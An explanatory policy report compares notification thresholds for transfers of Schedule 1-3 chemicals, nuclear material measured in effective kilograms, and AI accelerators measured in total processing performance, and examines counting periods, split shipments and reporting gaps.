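# Quantity thresholds for notifying transfers of chemicals, nuclear material and AI chips

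## Notification thresholds and the units they are measured in

A notification threshold is the amount of a controlled item at or above which a government or company must report a transfer to an authority, often before the item moves. Arms-control treaties and export laws set such thresholds for dangerous chemicals, nuclear material, fast computers and, more recently, AI chips. The amounts vary widely. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets no minimum for the nerve agent sarin, so both governments must announce a transfer of even a few milligrams before it crosses a border. Nine tonnes of natural uranium may leave a country without advance notice. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear material, measures it in "effective kilograms", a unit that weights the material by type and enrichment, and nine tonnes of natural uranium come to less than one effective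 kilogram.

The gap makes sense given who ships each material. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention Schedule 1 Chemicals* reproduces the convention's strictest list, which covers agents and precursors with little or no peaceful use, including sarin, soman, tabun and VX. Few laboratories have a reason to send any of them abroad, so a duty to report every milligram creates little paperwork. Natural uranium, by contrast, is the raw material of ordinary reactor fuel, and a country would need tonnes of it and an enrichment plant to make material for a bomb.

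### What a notification does

A transfer notification is a required report to an authority about a transfer. The requirement to notify does not by itself mean that the transfer needs the authority's consent. Notifications are useful partly because, when both sender and receiver report, the authority can check whether their accounts agree.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the convention, already makes this kind of check on the yearly trade reports that countries file for less dangerous chemicals. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022) gives an invented example. One country declares exporting 20 tonnes of triethanolamine, an industrial chemical, but the buyer's government declares importing 100 tonnes. Another country declares exporting 40 tonnes to the same buyer, whose government has no record of them. When the gap exceeds the chemical's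 reporting threshold, which is 30 tonnes for this class, OPCW staff write to the governments concerned to ask for an explanation. The explanation is often mundane. Someone may have entered the wrong chemical, a trader and its customer may both have declared the same import, or a ship may have left in December and arrived in January, so that the two governments reported its cargo in different years. A mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate, but weak evidence of diversion on its own.

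The other use of a notification is to allow time for an inspection. Under the IAEA's standard agreement, advance notice lets inspectors identify nuclear material before it leaves, check its quantity and composition if they can, and put seals on it. They may not delay the shipment to do this.

That last restriction separates a notification from a licence, which is permission that the authority can refuse. Many transfers need both. The US chemical regulations define an advance notification as notice of a company's "intention to export to or import from" another member country, according to *General Information and Overview of the Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations (CWCR)* from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control agency. A company that sends this notice must still obtain any licence it needs, according to the text of the regulations on CustomsMobile.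 US nuclear exports can also need both. *Circumstances requiring advance notification*, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule, requires notice of shipments above one effective kilogram that already have an export licence.

A quota caps the total quantity, even if every transfer is reported. Each member of the Chemical Weapons Convention may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals at any time, and may acquire no more than one tonne in a year, for all permitted purposes together. The same part of the treaty, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* reproduces, also requires each government to list every Schedule 1 transfer, with its quantity, recipient and purpose, within 90 days of the end of each year. Officials can compare these declarations with one another, but only after the transfers have taken place.

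Regulators' labels do not always follow these distinctions. Under a US provision called Notified Advanced Computing, exporters had to notify the government 25 days before sending certain lower-end AI chips to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025) explains that they also needed the government's approval, so the provision was in effect a licence requirement. Most other US rules on AI chips are explicitly licence or quota rules, but they are still relevant to the design of notifications because their drafters had to decide what quantities were too large for which recipients.

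### The five choices in a threshold

Suppose a law requires an exporter to notify the authorities 20 days before any shipment that would bring the total one buyer receives within a set period to 100 chips or more. Its drafters have made five choices: the unit (chips), the amount (100), the counting period (the time over which shipments add up), the counted recipient (the single buyer whose shipments add up), and the notice period (20 days).

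The counting period for a notification threshold can matter as much as the amount. For example, an exporter who sends one buyer 40 chips every month, starting in January, sends 480 in the year. The table shows what the exporter must report under different counting periods if the rest of the law stays the same.

| Counting period | Shipments to report in the first year | Chips in those shipments |
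|---|---|---|
| None; each shipment stands alone | 0 of 12 | 0 |
| Calendar quarter | 4 of 12 | 160 |
| Any three months in a row | 10 of 12 | 400 |
| Calendar year | 10 of 12 | 400 |

With no counting period, the exporter never has to notify the authorities of the trade. With calendar quarters, the running total passes 100 only in the last month of each quarter and then returns to zero. The bottom two rows give the same result in the first year but differ in the second, when a rolling three-month count covers all 12 shipments and a calendar-year count restarts on 1 January and misses two again. Under a calendar-year count, an exporter could send 90 chips in the last week of December and 90 more in the first week of January without reporting either shipment. A short rolling count can miss purchases that are more spread out. A buyer who takes 40 chips every four months, starting in January,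 never reaches 100 in any three-month period but reaches it in September under a calendar-year count.

The December and January deliveries are a split shipment, which is a transfer that someone divides into parts to keep each part below a threshold. Whether deliveries meet this definition depends on intent, which shipping records rarely show. An exporter who sends 40 chips a month may simply have a customer who wants that many.

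Exporters can divide a transfer among recipients as well as over time, so whether it must be reported depends on which recipient is counted. If five subsidiaries of one company each order 90 chips in the same week, none of the orders is reportable when counted by buyer, but the total is 450 when counted by parent company or by country. Wider counts are harder to apply because an exporter knows only its own sales. A US provision of January 2025 limited how much each ultimate consignee, the principal party abroad that finally receives the goods, could obtain in a calendar year from all exporters combined. An exporter could not work out from its own records how much of that allowance a customer had already used, so it had to rely on the customer's word or on a tally that someone else kept.

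A notice period must give the authority enough time to do what it intends with the notice, and if the notice passes through several bodies, each needs part of that time. For example, American companies must notify the Bureau of Industry and Security 45 days before a Schedule 1 export, and the US government must notify the OPCW 30 days before it, which leaves US officials about two weeks to process the notice.

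The unit is the part of a threshold most likely to become outdated. Weight works well enough for chemicals, since a kilogram of sarin is as dangerous today as it was in 1993. Computing has no such stable measure. The United States once rated computers for export in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) records that officials from four departments had concluded that the formula could not keep up with changes in computer design. It gave similar scores to machines built from cheap, widely available processors and to specialised high-end systems of much greater military interest. Raising or lowering the limit would not have fixed this, because either change would have affected both kinds of machine alike.

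### AI accelerators and three ways to measure them

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models. A model is a very large collection of numbers, and training or using it means multiplying and adding those numbers in enormous quantities. An accelerator performs thousands of similar calculations at the same time, while an ordinary processor is designed to handle a varied stream of instructions quickly. The best-known accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to draw images on screens, but the US control list also names tensor processing units, neural processors and several other designs.

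Analysts usually measure AI chips against the H100, a GPU from the American company Nvidia, although newer chips have overtaken it. The fastest version has 80 billion transistors and 80 gigabytes of memory, draws up to 700 watts, and comes in servers of four or eight. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, or a little over $30,000 each. They argue that governments can realistically track AI chips because they are expensive and specialised and because frontier AI development needs thousands of them. This argument is persuasive for large clusters but applies much less to a shipment of a dozen chips.

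A drafter can measure a consignment of AI chips by the number of chips, the performance of each chip, or the consignment's total computing power. The choice can affect which consignments require notification. For example, one consignment might contain 100 H100s and another 400 older chips, each with a quarter of an H100's computing power. A threshold of 200 chips would cover only the older chips. A per-chip performance threshold set at half an H100's would cover only the H100s, even if the buyer ordered only one. The two consignments have the same total computing power, so a threshold in that unit would cover both or neither.

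If a threshold is set as a number of chips, a customs officer can check it by opening the box and counting. But each new generation of chips is more powerful, so a fixed number lets more computing power go unreported over time unless someone lowers it. A threshold set as total computing power becomes stricter over time, because fewer chips are needed to reach it.

### Total processing performance

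Both performance measures need a figure for what one chip can do. US export law uses total processing performance, or TPP, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. One such operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), which is the basic step in running an AI model. The formula multiplies by 2 because manufacturers conventionally count the multiplication and the addition as two operations in their datasheets. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers being multiplied, or in the longer one if they differ. Chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, and multiplying by bit length offsets this. A chip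 that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. The score of a chip with several processing units is the sum of the units' scores.

NVIDIA advertises the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the numbers because they are zero. The US definition excludes sparsity, so the relevant rate is half that, about 989 trillion. NVIDIA counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so this rate already includes the formula's factor of 2. Multiplying it by the bit length gives 989 × 16 = 15,824.

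An exporter could get this score badly wrong, by mistake or on purpose. Using the advertised figure would give the H100 about twice the score. The University of Tübingen's *H100*, a page of specifications for the university's own machines, lists a top rate of 67 trillion operations a second at 64 bits, the precision that scientific simulations often need. That works out at 4,288 TPP, which is below the 4,800 at which the strictest US chip controls begin. The regulation rules out the 64-bit score by requiring the highest score the chip achieves at any bit length.

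The size of a consignment is the sum of the TPP of every chip in it. US licence applicants must already enter this total on the form, according to the instructions on CustomsMobile. Because the totals are unwieldy, many analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, each worth 15,824 TPP. The US limit per consignee mentioned earlier was 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100-equivalents. The same package of rules gave most countries an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents, beyond which officials would presume against granting a licence. The Trump administration dropped the package in May 2025, before companies had to comply. For a different purpose, Scher and colleagues propose a far lower limit, under which nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility.

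Nvidia sells a slower version of the H100 on a plug-in card, which performs about 756 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and so counts as roughly three-quarters of an H100-equivalent. Its memory delivers 2 terabytes of data a second, about 60 per cent of the faster version's 3.35. TPP takes no account of memory, although a chip that has to wait for data never reaches its theoretical peak. US regulators control high-bandwidth memory separately, with a threshold in gigabytes per second per square millimetre.

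## Chemical weapons agents: thirty days' notice for any amount

A single sentence in the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex sets the notice rule for Schedule 1 chemicals. Both governments must notify the OPCW at least 30 days before "any transfer to another State Party" (another country that has joined the convention), according to the text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. Because each transfer requires its own notice, there is no need to set a counting period or decide whose receipts to add together. The drafters had to settle only the list of chemicals and the length of the notice.

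Under neighbouring paragraphs, a government may send a Schedule 1 chemical only to another member and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, such as checking whether defence equipment works. The recipient may not pass it on to a third country. Each government also lists the transfer in its yearly declaration, due by the end of the following March. The OPCW should therefore have four records of a lawful transfer: an advance notice and a declaration from each side. Comparing them can reveal a planned transfer that never took place or one that a government failed to report.

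American companies must give their own government 45 days' notice of imports as well as exports. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Activities Involving Schedule 1 Chemicals*, the company sends a letter by fax, post or courier giving the chemical's name and structure, the quantity in grams, the planned date, the purpose, and the names and street addresses of both parties. The bureau replies with the earliest date the shipment may go. Trading companies must also give notice, as must laboratories that produce too little to declare.

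A company can send the notice before or after applying for its export licence, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advance notification and annual report of all exports of Schedule 1 chemicals*. The company must also report the previous year's actual exports by 13 February, which gives officials about six weeks to compile the national declaration.

In practice, the US rule lets companies count the Schedule 1 content of a mixture as zero if it is below 0.5 per cent and consists of unavoidable by-products or impurities. Because the limit is a concentration, the exempt amount grows with the size of the shipment. Ten tonnes of a product with 0.4 per cent of a Schedule 1 impurity would contain 40 kilograms of it and need no notice. The safeguard is the requirement that the chemicals be unavoidable, and to check this an official has to know how the company makes the product.

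### The saxitoxin exception

Members of the convention have relaxed the 30-day rule for one Schedule 1 chemical, saxitoxin, which food-safety laboratories need for testing shellfish. Some marine plankton produce this poison, and it accumulates in shellfish that feed on them. People who eat the shellfish can die of paralytic shellfish poisoning. The standard test for contaminated shellfish used mice, and laboratories had to calibrate it with a known amount of saxitoxin.

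One supplier shipped its calibration standard in units of only 360 micrograms, about a third of a milligram, according to the OPCW's *Technical Seminar on Saxitoxin* (1998), a summary of a two-day meeting of scientists and government experts that September. Before the convention's transfer rules applied, a laboratory could receive a new supply within days, but afterwards it could wait six or eight weeks. The thirty days' notice explains a little over four of those weeks, and national paperwork presumably accounted for the rest.

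A laboratory could have kept a larger reserve, but it would have had to guess how much testing it would need, because nobody could predict when or where a red tide would appear or how long the shellfish would stay poisonous. More than 30 countries had monitoring programmes by then. Importers increasingly insisted on the tests, so a late delivery could also hold up a country's seafood exports.

Thirteen scientists at the seminar signed a statement that the notification period "puts at risk human lives". They asked that urgent research and health needs be met through transfers of less than 5 milligrams. The seminar's summary gives no example of a death that followed a late delivery, so their case rested on the longer waits and on how dangerous the poisoning is. It was still a strong case, because the delay added very little security when the quantities needed for shellfish monitoring were far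 below a single lethal dose for a human.

About a year later, the members exempted transfers of 5 milligrams or less of saxitoxin for medical or diagnostic purposes from the 30-day period. Governments must notify the OPCW of these transfers by the time they take place, and American companies must notify the Bureau of Industry and Security at least three days ahead, instead of 45. The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* records the exemption as a new paragraph of the annex, 5bis, which took effect on 31 October 1999 and was corrected the following March. The members added it under Article XV, which has a simpler procedure for administrative and technical changes to the annexes than for amendments to the treaty itself.

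The exception shortens the notice period but keeps the duty to notify. Both governments still report every transfer and list it in their yearly declarations. Exempting small amounts altogether would have helped the laboratories just as much, but it would have left the OPCW with no record of how many small shipments one buyer was receiving.

The 5-milligram limit applies to each transfer, with no counting period, so it is the only part of the Schedule 1 notice rule where an exporter could benefit from splitting a shipment. An exporter with an order for 20 milligrams could send four parcels of 5 milligrams and avoid the 30-day wait. The OPCW would still receive notice of all four, so the exporter could not hide the total, and four parcels to the same address would look odder than one.

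The change also met only part of the scientists' request. It covers medical and diagnostic transfers, but transfers for other research still need 30 days' notice. Some of that research depended on a radioactive form of saxitoxin, and the seminar heard that supplies had stopped except in countries able to purify it themselves. Some projects, including work on antidotes, had stopped completely. Paragraph 5bis left in place the ban on sending Schedule 1 chemicals on to a third country, so supply chains through several countries remained illegal.

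### Why so few notices arrive

The OPCW's report on its work in 2024 (OPCW, 2025) gives the most recent count of these transfers. Seventeen countries declared a total of 29 for 2023, or about one every 12 or 13 days worldwide. Both the sending and receiving countries had notified and declared 28 of them, and only the receiving country had reported the other. With so few transfers, a small office can read every notice and call any government that has failed to report one.

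Several features of the treaty keep the number low. Schedule 1 chemicals have few permitted uses, and most of those need very little material. Imports also count towards each country's limit of one tonne, so governments already have a reason to track them. Only 28 facilities, in 24 countries, were making the chemicals in declarable amounts at the end of 2024, and OPCW inspectors visited 11 of them that year.

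The count of 29 includes only transfers that at least one government reported, so the true number could be higher. The count may also be low partly because the rule is burdensome. Legitimate users can give up on a chemical when the transfer rules become too awkward, as happened with radioactive saxitoxin. Most people would accept losing some legitimate use of nerve agents, but such losses would matter more in a busy commercial trade, such as the one in American AI chips, for which Malaysia adopted a 30-day notice rule in 2025.

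### Thresholds for production

The same part of the annex does set quantity thresholds for making Schedule 1 chemicals. A laboratory that synthesises less than 100 grams a year in total for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes does not have to declare anything to the OPCW and receives no routine inspections. A facility that makes between 100 grams and 10 kilograms a year for these purposes needs its government's approval. The government must send the OPCW a technical description at least 180 days before a new facility of this kind starts work, and inspectors may then visit it. Each country may also approve one facility to make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes.

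Any larger production must take place at a "single small-scale facility", and each country may have only one. The treaty limits the facility's equipment as well as its output. No reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, and the vessels above 5 litres may hold no more than 500 litres combined. Vessel size is easier to verify than past output because an inspector can check it at any time.

Under these rules, a chemist could make 50 grams of a Schedule 1 chemical without the OPCW learning of it, but could not send a milligram to a colleague abroad until two governments had given 30 days' notice. One explanation is that notices of 29 transfers a year are easy to handle, while a duty to declare every synthesis would affect many research laboratories. A transfer also changes which government is responsible for the material, and both governments have to count it towards their limits.

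Unlike the notice rule, the production threshold can be avoided by splitting up the work, because it applies to each facility separately. Five laboratories that each made 90 grams would produce 450 grams in total, and none would have to declare it. The national limit of one tonne would still cover their output, but the OPCW would have no declarations from which to calculate the total.

US regulations deal with a narrower form of splitting. If a company sells a facility during the year, the seller and the buyer must each report production for their part of the year, even if each made less than 100 grams there. The Bureau of Industry and Security adds the two figures together, so a change of owner does not restart the count. If the total is still below the threshold, the Bureau returns the forms.

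### Schedules 2 and 3: yearly totals

The convention treats Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals very differently from Schedule 1 chemicals, although many of them are ingredients of the same weapons. Both groups have large civilian markets. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, Schedule 2 chemicals are used in products such as flame retardants, inks, insecticides and epoxy resins, and Schedule 3 chemicals in products such as plastics, batteries and toiletries. The OPCW reports that in 2023, 59 countries took part in transfers of about 9,336 tonnes of Schedule 2 chemicals, and 124 countries in transfers of about 569,311 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals.

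For trade between members, governments report annual totals instead of giving advance notice of individual shipments. Each government declares how much of each chemical its country imported from and exported to each trading partner in the previous calendar year. These figures are due within 90 days of the end of the year, so the OPCW may first learn of a shipment made in early January almost 15 months later. Of the 102 governments that filed declarations of past activities in 2024, 76 met the deadline.

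Governments rely on companies for the figures, and companies report only trade above certain amounts. The table gives the US thresholds from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), a guide for exporters and importers. The amounts apply to a company's trade in one chemical over a calendar year. The last column gives the concentration below which a mixture did not count.

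| Chemical | Company reports its yearly exports or imports above | Mixtures exempt below |
|---|---|---|
| BZ, an incapacitating agent (Schedule 2) | 1 kg | 30% by weight |
| Amiton, a former insecticide, and PFIB, a toxic industrial gas (Schedule 2) | 100 kg | 30% by weight |
| All other Schedule 2 chemicals | 1 tonne | 30% by weight |
| Schedule 3 chemicals | 30 tonnes | 80% by weight |

The treaty uses the same three Schedule 2 amounts to decide which plants must declare their activities. A plant must file a declaration if it exceeded the amount in any of the previous three calendar years or expects to exceed it in the next. A plant that exceeds the amount in one year must therefore keep declaring for three more, and its owner cannot avoid this by moving some production from December to January. At ten times these amounts, the plant is also liable to inspection.

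Mixture limits exempt ordinary products from reporting. Thiodiglycol, for example, can be used to make mustard gas but is also an ingredient of ballpoint ink. But a limit based on concentration alone ignores quantity. Twenty tonnes of a 29 per cent thiodiglycol solution contain 5.8 tonnes of the chemical, nearly six times the reporting threshold, yet needed no report under the 2006 US rule. The treaty's test for mixtures in plant declarations is better on quantity because it is based on the total weight of the chemical and how easily someone could recover it. It is also vaguer, and the treaty left the members to agree on guidelines later.

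Concentration also affected whether a product could go to countries outside the convention, which had not accepted inspections. Under the 2006 guide, US exporters could send these countries a 7 per cent thiodiglycol mixture, subject to anti-terrorism controls, but not a 20 per cent mixture. Exporters could send them Schedule 3 chemicals, the least restricted class, only if the buyer's government certified their use, and this requirement applied to any quantity, including samples.

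### Sample shipments

A separate US exemption covers samples of chemicals that could be used to make weapons, including many on Schedules 2 and 3. Exporters normally need a licence to send these chemicals to certain countries. Under the US control list, they can send samples without one if each consignee receives no more than 200 kilograms, or one 55-gallon container, of any single chemical in a calendar year.

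Here the limit applies to the total shipped to each consignee. An exporter cannot avoid it by sending 20 kilograms every fortnight, because the eleventh shipment would take the total past 200 kilograms. The consignee may not resell the samples or pass them on, which makes it harder to collect them through several buyers. However, an exporter can check the limit only against its own sales, and the count restarts each January. The limit also applies to each chemical separately, so a buyer could receive 200 kilograms of each of several ingredients.

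### Figures that do not match

The two sides' yearly totals usually disagree, so they are not a useful check. The declarations for 2023 showed 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals between members, of which 807 were above the declaration threshold. The OPCW found discrepancies in 567 of those 807, or 70 per cent, involving 89 countries. Because governments declare totals by trading partner, each "transfer" is probably a year's trade in one chemical between two countries, which may include many shipments.

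Clerical errors and year-end timing cause some of the discrepancies, but the thresholds can cause others. Suppose three American companies each export 900 kilograms of a Schedule 2 chemical with a one-tonne threshold, all to the same foreign importer. None of them has to report it, so the chemical may be missing from the US total. The importer has bought 2.7 tonnes, which its government declares. The two governments' accounts then differ by more than the threshold, although everyone has followed the rules. Their accounts can also differ over a single drum if they apply different mixture limits.

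A zero threshold avoids this problem because both governments must report each individual transfer, whatever its size. That probably helps to explain why both sides reported 28 of the 29 Schedule 1 transfers. The comparison makes the Schedule 1 rule look somewhat better than it is, because the OPCW's figure shows only that both sides filed, not that their quantities agreed, and 29 transfers are easier to track than hundreds. Still, officials can properly investigate one incomplete entry in 29, while a real diversion is easy to overlook when 70 per cent of the larger entries contain a discrepancy.

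### Concealment and false labels

Splitting a shipment of Schedule 1 chemicals only creates more paperwork for a sender who obeys the rules. A sender who wants to hide a transfer has no reason to split it and will either not report it or ship the chemical under another name. If one government knows about the transfer and reports it, the OPCW can see that the other did not. If both governments are hiding it, or smugglers have deceived both, the OPCW receives no notice.

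The notice rule does little to help the OPCW detect false labels. Part VI of the annex provides for inspections of facilities that make Schedule 1 chemicals, but it does not give the OPCW any task during the 30 days or a procedure for opening a consignment before it leaves, whereas IAEA inspectors may open consignments of nuclear material before they leave. The sender and the recipient may also both be laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year. Such laboratories must notify the government before they send or receive a Schedule 1 chemical, but OPCW inspectors do not routinely visit them.

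Inspections elsewhere give the OPCW an independent source of evidence. Inspectors visit Schedule 2 plants partly to verify that no Schedule 1 chemical is present. Chemical analysis can identify a substance even if it is mislabelled, but inspectors took samples for analysis in only 6 of their 200 industry inspections in 2024, and in only one during the three years before that. A government that suspects another of cheating can also request a "challenge inspection" at short notice, though none did in 2024.

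Syria shows how long concealment can last, even under close scrutiny. It joined the convention in 2013 and had to declare its entire chemical weapons programme. Eleven years later, OPCW staff were still asking its government to explain shortcomings in that declaration. After the government fell in December 2024, the staff began planning a larger effort to establish the programme's full extent. The declaration concerned weapons and facilities rather than transfers, but transfer notices also depend on a government's willingness to report.

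A zero threshold covers only the chemicals on the list. When attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, Schedule 1 did not include the Novichok agents. The convention already prohibited their use as weapons, as it does for any toxic chemical, but the 30-day notice rule did not apply to them until the members' decision to add them to the schedule took effect on 7 June 2020.

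## Nuclear material: the effective kilogram and the three-month count

Unlike the rule for sarin, the IAEA's rules for nuclear material require advance notice only above a set amount, one effective kilogram. Smaller shipments between the same two countries also need notice if they add up to more than that within three months.

Both rules come from the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), a model text better known as INFCIRC/153. Countries that have promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons base their own IAEA agreements on this text, and those agreements let the agency inspect all their peaceful nuclear material. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, 184 countries had such a comprehensive agreement in force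 at the end of 2024. Only four countries without nuclear weapons had none.

### Calculating effective kilograms

The unit puts different nuclear materials on one scale. For uranium, the calculation depends on enrichment, which is the share of the total weight made up of uranium-235 and uranium-233, the isotopes that can sustain a chain reaction. Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Fuel for power reactors is typically enriched to around 4 per cent, and uranium for weapons to around 90 per cent. The model agreement defines the number of effective kilograms as follows:

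- for plutonium, the weight in kilograms
- for uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment
- for uranium between 0.5 and 1 per cent, which includes natural uranium, the weight multiplied by 0.0001
- for depleted uranium at 0.5 per cent or below, and for thorium, the weight multiplied by 0.00005

The formula treats enrichment as a fraction, so 4 per cent is 0.04. A consignment of 625 kilograms of 4 per cent uranium therefore equals 625 × 0.04 × 0.04, or one effective kilogram. At 20 per cent enrichment, 25 kilograms is enough, and at 90 per cent, about 1.23 kilograms. One effective kilogram also equals 10 tonnes of natural uranium or 20 tonnes of thorium.

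Squaring the enrichment makes each kilogram of uranium-235 count for more when it is more concentrated. Multiplying the weight of the uranium by the enrichment only once would give the weight of uranium-235 in the consignment. For example, 125 kilograms of uranium at 4 per cent enrichment, 25 kilograms at 20 per cent and 5.6 kilograms at 90 per cent each contain about 5 kilograms of uranium-235, but they count as 0.2, 1 and 4.5 effective kilograms respectively.

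More enriched uranium probably gets extra weight because it leaves a bomb-maker with less work to do. Uranium at 90 per cent needs no further enrichment, while uranium at 4 per cent must first go through an enrichment plant, which takes time and gives inspectors a chance to notice. Total computing power, the corresponding measure for AI chips, has no such weighting. Two chips with half the performance of an H100 count as one H100-equivalent, but if regulators squared performance in the same way, the pair would count as half of one.

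Below 1 per cent enrichment, the fixed multipliers make the threshold stricter than squaring the enrichment would. With squaring, one effective kilogram of natural uranium would be about 20 tonnes instead of 10. For depleted uranium at 0.3 per cent, it would be 111 tonnes instead of 20.

The number of effective kilograms does not depend on the material's chemical form. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram whether it is pure metal or contained in highly radioactive spent fuel. The IAEA (2022) estimates that a country with all the necessary plants ready could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in 7 to 10 days, but would need one to three months if it started from spent fuel. A drafter who wanted the threshold to reflect how soon a shipment could be used in a bomb would have to add a second factor for chemical form.

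### Comparison with the amount needed for a bomb

The IAEA sets its inspection goals using another measure, the significant quantity, which is the approximate amount of a material at which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. This amount allows for losses during processing, so it is larger than the amount that ends up in the device. For enriched uranium, the significant quantity is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 if the enrichment is 20 per cent or more, and 75 kilograms of uranium-235 if it is lower. The table converts these figures into the total weight of uranium at each enrichment.

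| Material | One effective kilogram | One significant quantity | Notice threshold as a share of a significant quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 1 kg | 8 kg | 12.5% |
| Uranium at 90% | 1.23 kg | 27.8 kg | 4.4% |
| Uranium at 20% | 25 kg | 125 kg | 20% |
| Uranium at 4% | 625 kg | 1,875 kg | 33% |
| Natural uranium | 10 t | 10 t | 100% |
| Depleted uranium (0.5% or below) and thorium | 20 t | 20 t | 100% |

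The fraction of a significant quantity that triggers notice therefore varies by material. A buyer would need 23 shipments of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, each just below the threshold, to collect a significant quantity. With natural uranium, a country could export a full significant quantity, 10 tonnes, in one shipment without advance notice. That amount is exactly one effective kilogram, and the rule applies only to amounts "exceeding" it.

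This design is reasonable if inspectors can rely on finding the later steps. A country would first have to enrich the natural uranium, or irradiate it in a reactor and extract the plutonium. The IAEA estimates that this conversion would take 3 to 12 months, assuming the plants already exist. Inspectors who know about those plants have several more chances to detect a diversion. But if the country has built a secret enrichment plant, the uranium shipment may be one of the few visible signs, and a 10-tonne threshold looks much too high.

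The percentages also jump at 20 per cent enrichment, where the significant quantity falls from 75 to 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The effective kilogram has no such step, so the notice threshold rises from about a fifteenth of a significant quantity just below 20 per cent to a fifth at 20 per cent.

One explanation for the poor fit between the two measures is that the effective kilogram is also used for other purposes. The IAEA's safeguards rules already used it in the 1960s, and the model agreement also uses it to determine how much inspection a site can receive. Any place that customarily uses more than one effective kilogram counts as a nuclear facility. A facility with up to five effective kilograms can have no more than one routine inspection a year.

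Above that, the limit depends on the material as well as the amount. For most plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, the yearly maximum is 30 × √E inspector-days or 450, whichever is greater. E is the larger of the plant's stock and its yearly throughput, measured in effective kilograms. For other plants, apart from reactors and sealed stores, the maximum is 100 + 0.4 × E. A plutonium plant with 400 effective kilograms could therefore receive up to 600 inspector-days a year, while a plant making reactor fuel from 4 per cent uranium could receive only 260 for the same number of effective kilograms. The drafters evidently considered an effective kilogram more worrying in some materials than in others, and they adjusted for this in the inspection formulas but not in the notice threshold.

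### Notice before packing and unpacking

Paragraph 92 of the model agreement requires a government to notify the IAEA of any planned export of more than one effective kilogram, after the parties have agreed the contract and normally at least two weeks before the operator prepares the material for shipping. The government must give the destination country, the expected quantity and composition if possible, the place and date of packing, and the approximate dates of dispatch and arrival. It must also say at what point in the journey the receiving country will become responsible for the material.

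The two-week notice period ends when the material is packed, before it departs, so that inspectors can check it while they can still reach it. They may visit any packing location listed in the notice and need to give the government only 24 hours' warning, so two weeks is enough time to arrange a visit.

Import notices, under paragraph 95, can come much later. The receiving government must send one as far ahead as possible, but the only firm deadline is the day it becomes responsible for the material, which may be the day the shipment arrives. The notice is meant to let inspectors check the consignment as the operator unpacks it, but they cannot delay the unpacking and must give 24 hours' warning of their visit. If the government sends its notice on the day of arrival and the operator opens the containers that afternoon, the inspectors will miss the unpacking. The exporting country's notice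 should have alerted them weeks earlier, so the late deadline matters most when the exporter has not reported.

Countries that the material only passes through do not become responsible for it, so only the exporting and receiving countries report the transfer to the IAEA. If the IAEA does not apply safeguards at the destination, the exporting government must arrange for the recipient to confirm the transfer to the IAEA within three months of taking responsibility for the material. A government must also send a special report if material may have been lost on the way, and a significant delay can be enough to require one.

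The five countries that the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states report their exports and imports voluntarily. In its letter in the IAEA's *Notification to the Agency of Exports and Imports of Nuclear Material* (1991), China promises notice of exports above one effective kilogram, normally ten days ahead. The letter has no rule for adding shipments together.

### Adding shipments over three months

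To catch split shipments, paragraph 92 also covers "successive shipments to the same State within a period of three months" if each is below one effective kilogram but the total is above it. Paragraph 95 applies the same rule to imports from one country. The text does not mention calendar quarters, so the period is most naturally read as any three months in a row.

The threshold applies to the total sent to a country, so splitting an order among several buyers there does not avoid the rule. If five laboratories in one country each receive 300 grams of plutonium from the same foreign supplier in a month, the total is 1.5 effective kilograms and the exporting government must give notice.

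Mixing materials does not avoid the threshold either, because the effective kilogram is a common unit for adding up different materials. A shipment of 500 grams of plutonium counts as 0.5 effective kilograms and another of 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 4 per cent counts as 0.64, so together they exceed the threshold. The US exemption for chemical samples is weaker in this respect because it has a separate limit for each chemical.

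However, the count does not combine different suppliers. If a country bought 900 grams of plutonium from each of five other countries in the same month, it would receive 4.5 kilograms, more than half a significant quantity. Neither it nor its suppliers would have to give advance notice, because the export and import rules both count trade between each pair of countries separately. An exporter can also send just under one effective kilogram to the same country every three months without notice, whereas nuclear suppliers' limits for some other materials apply to twelve-month periods.

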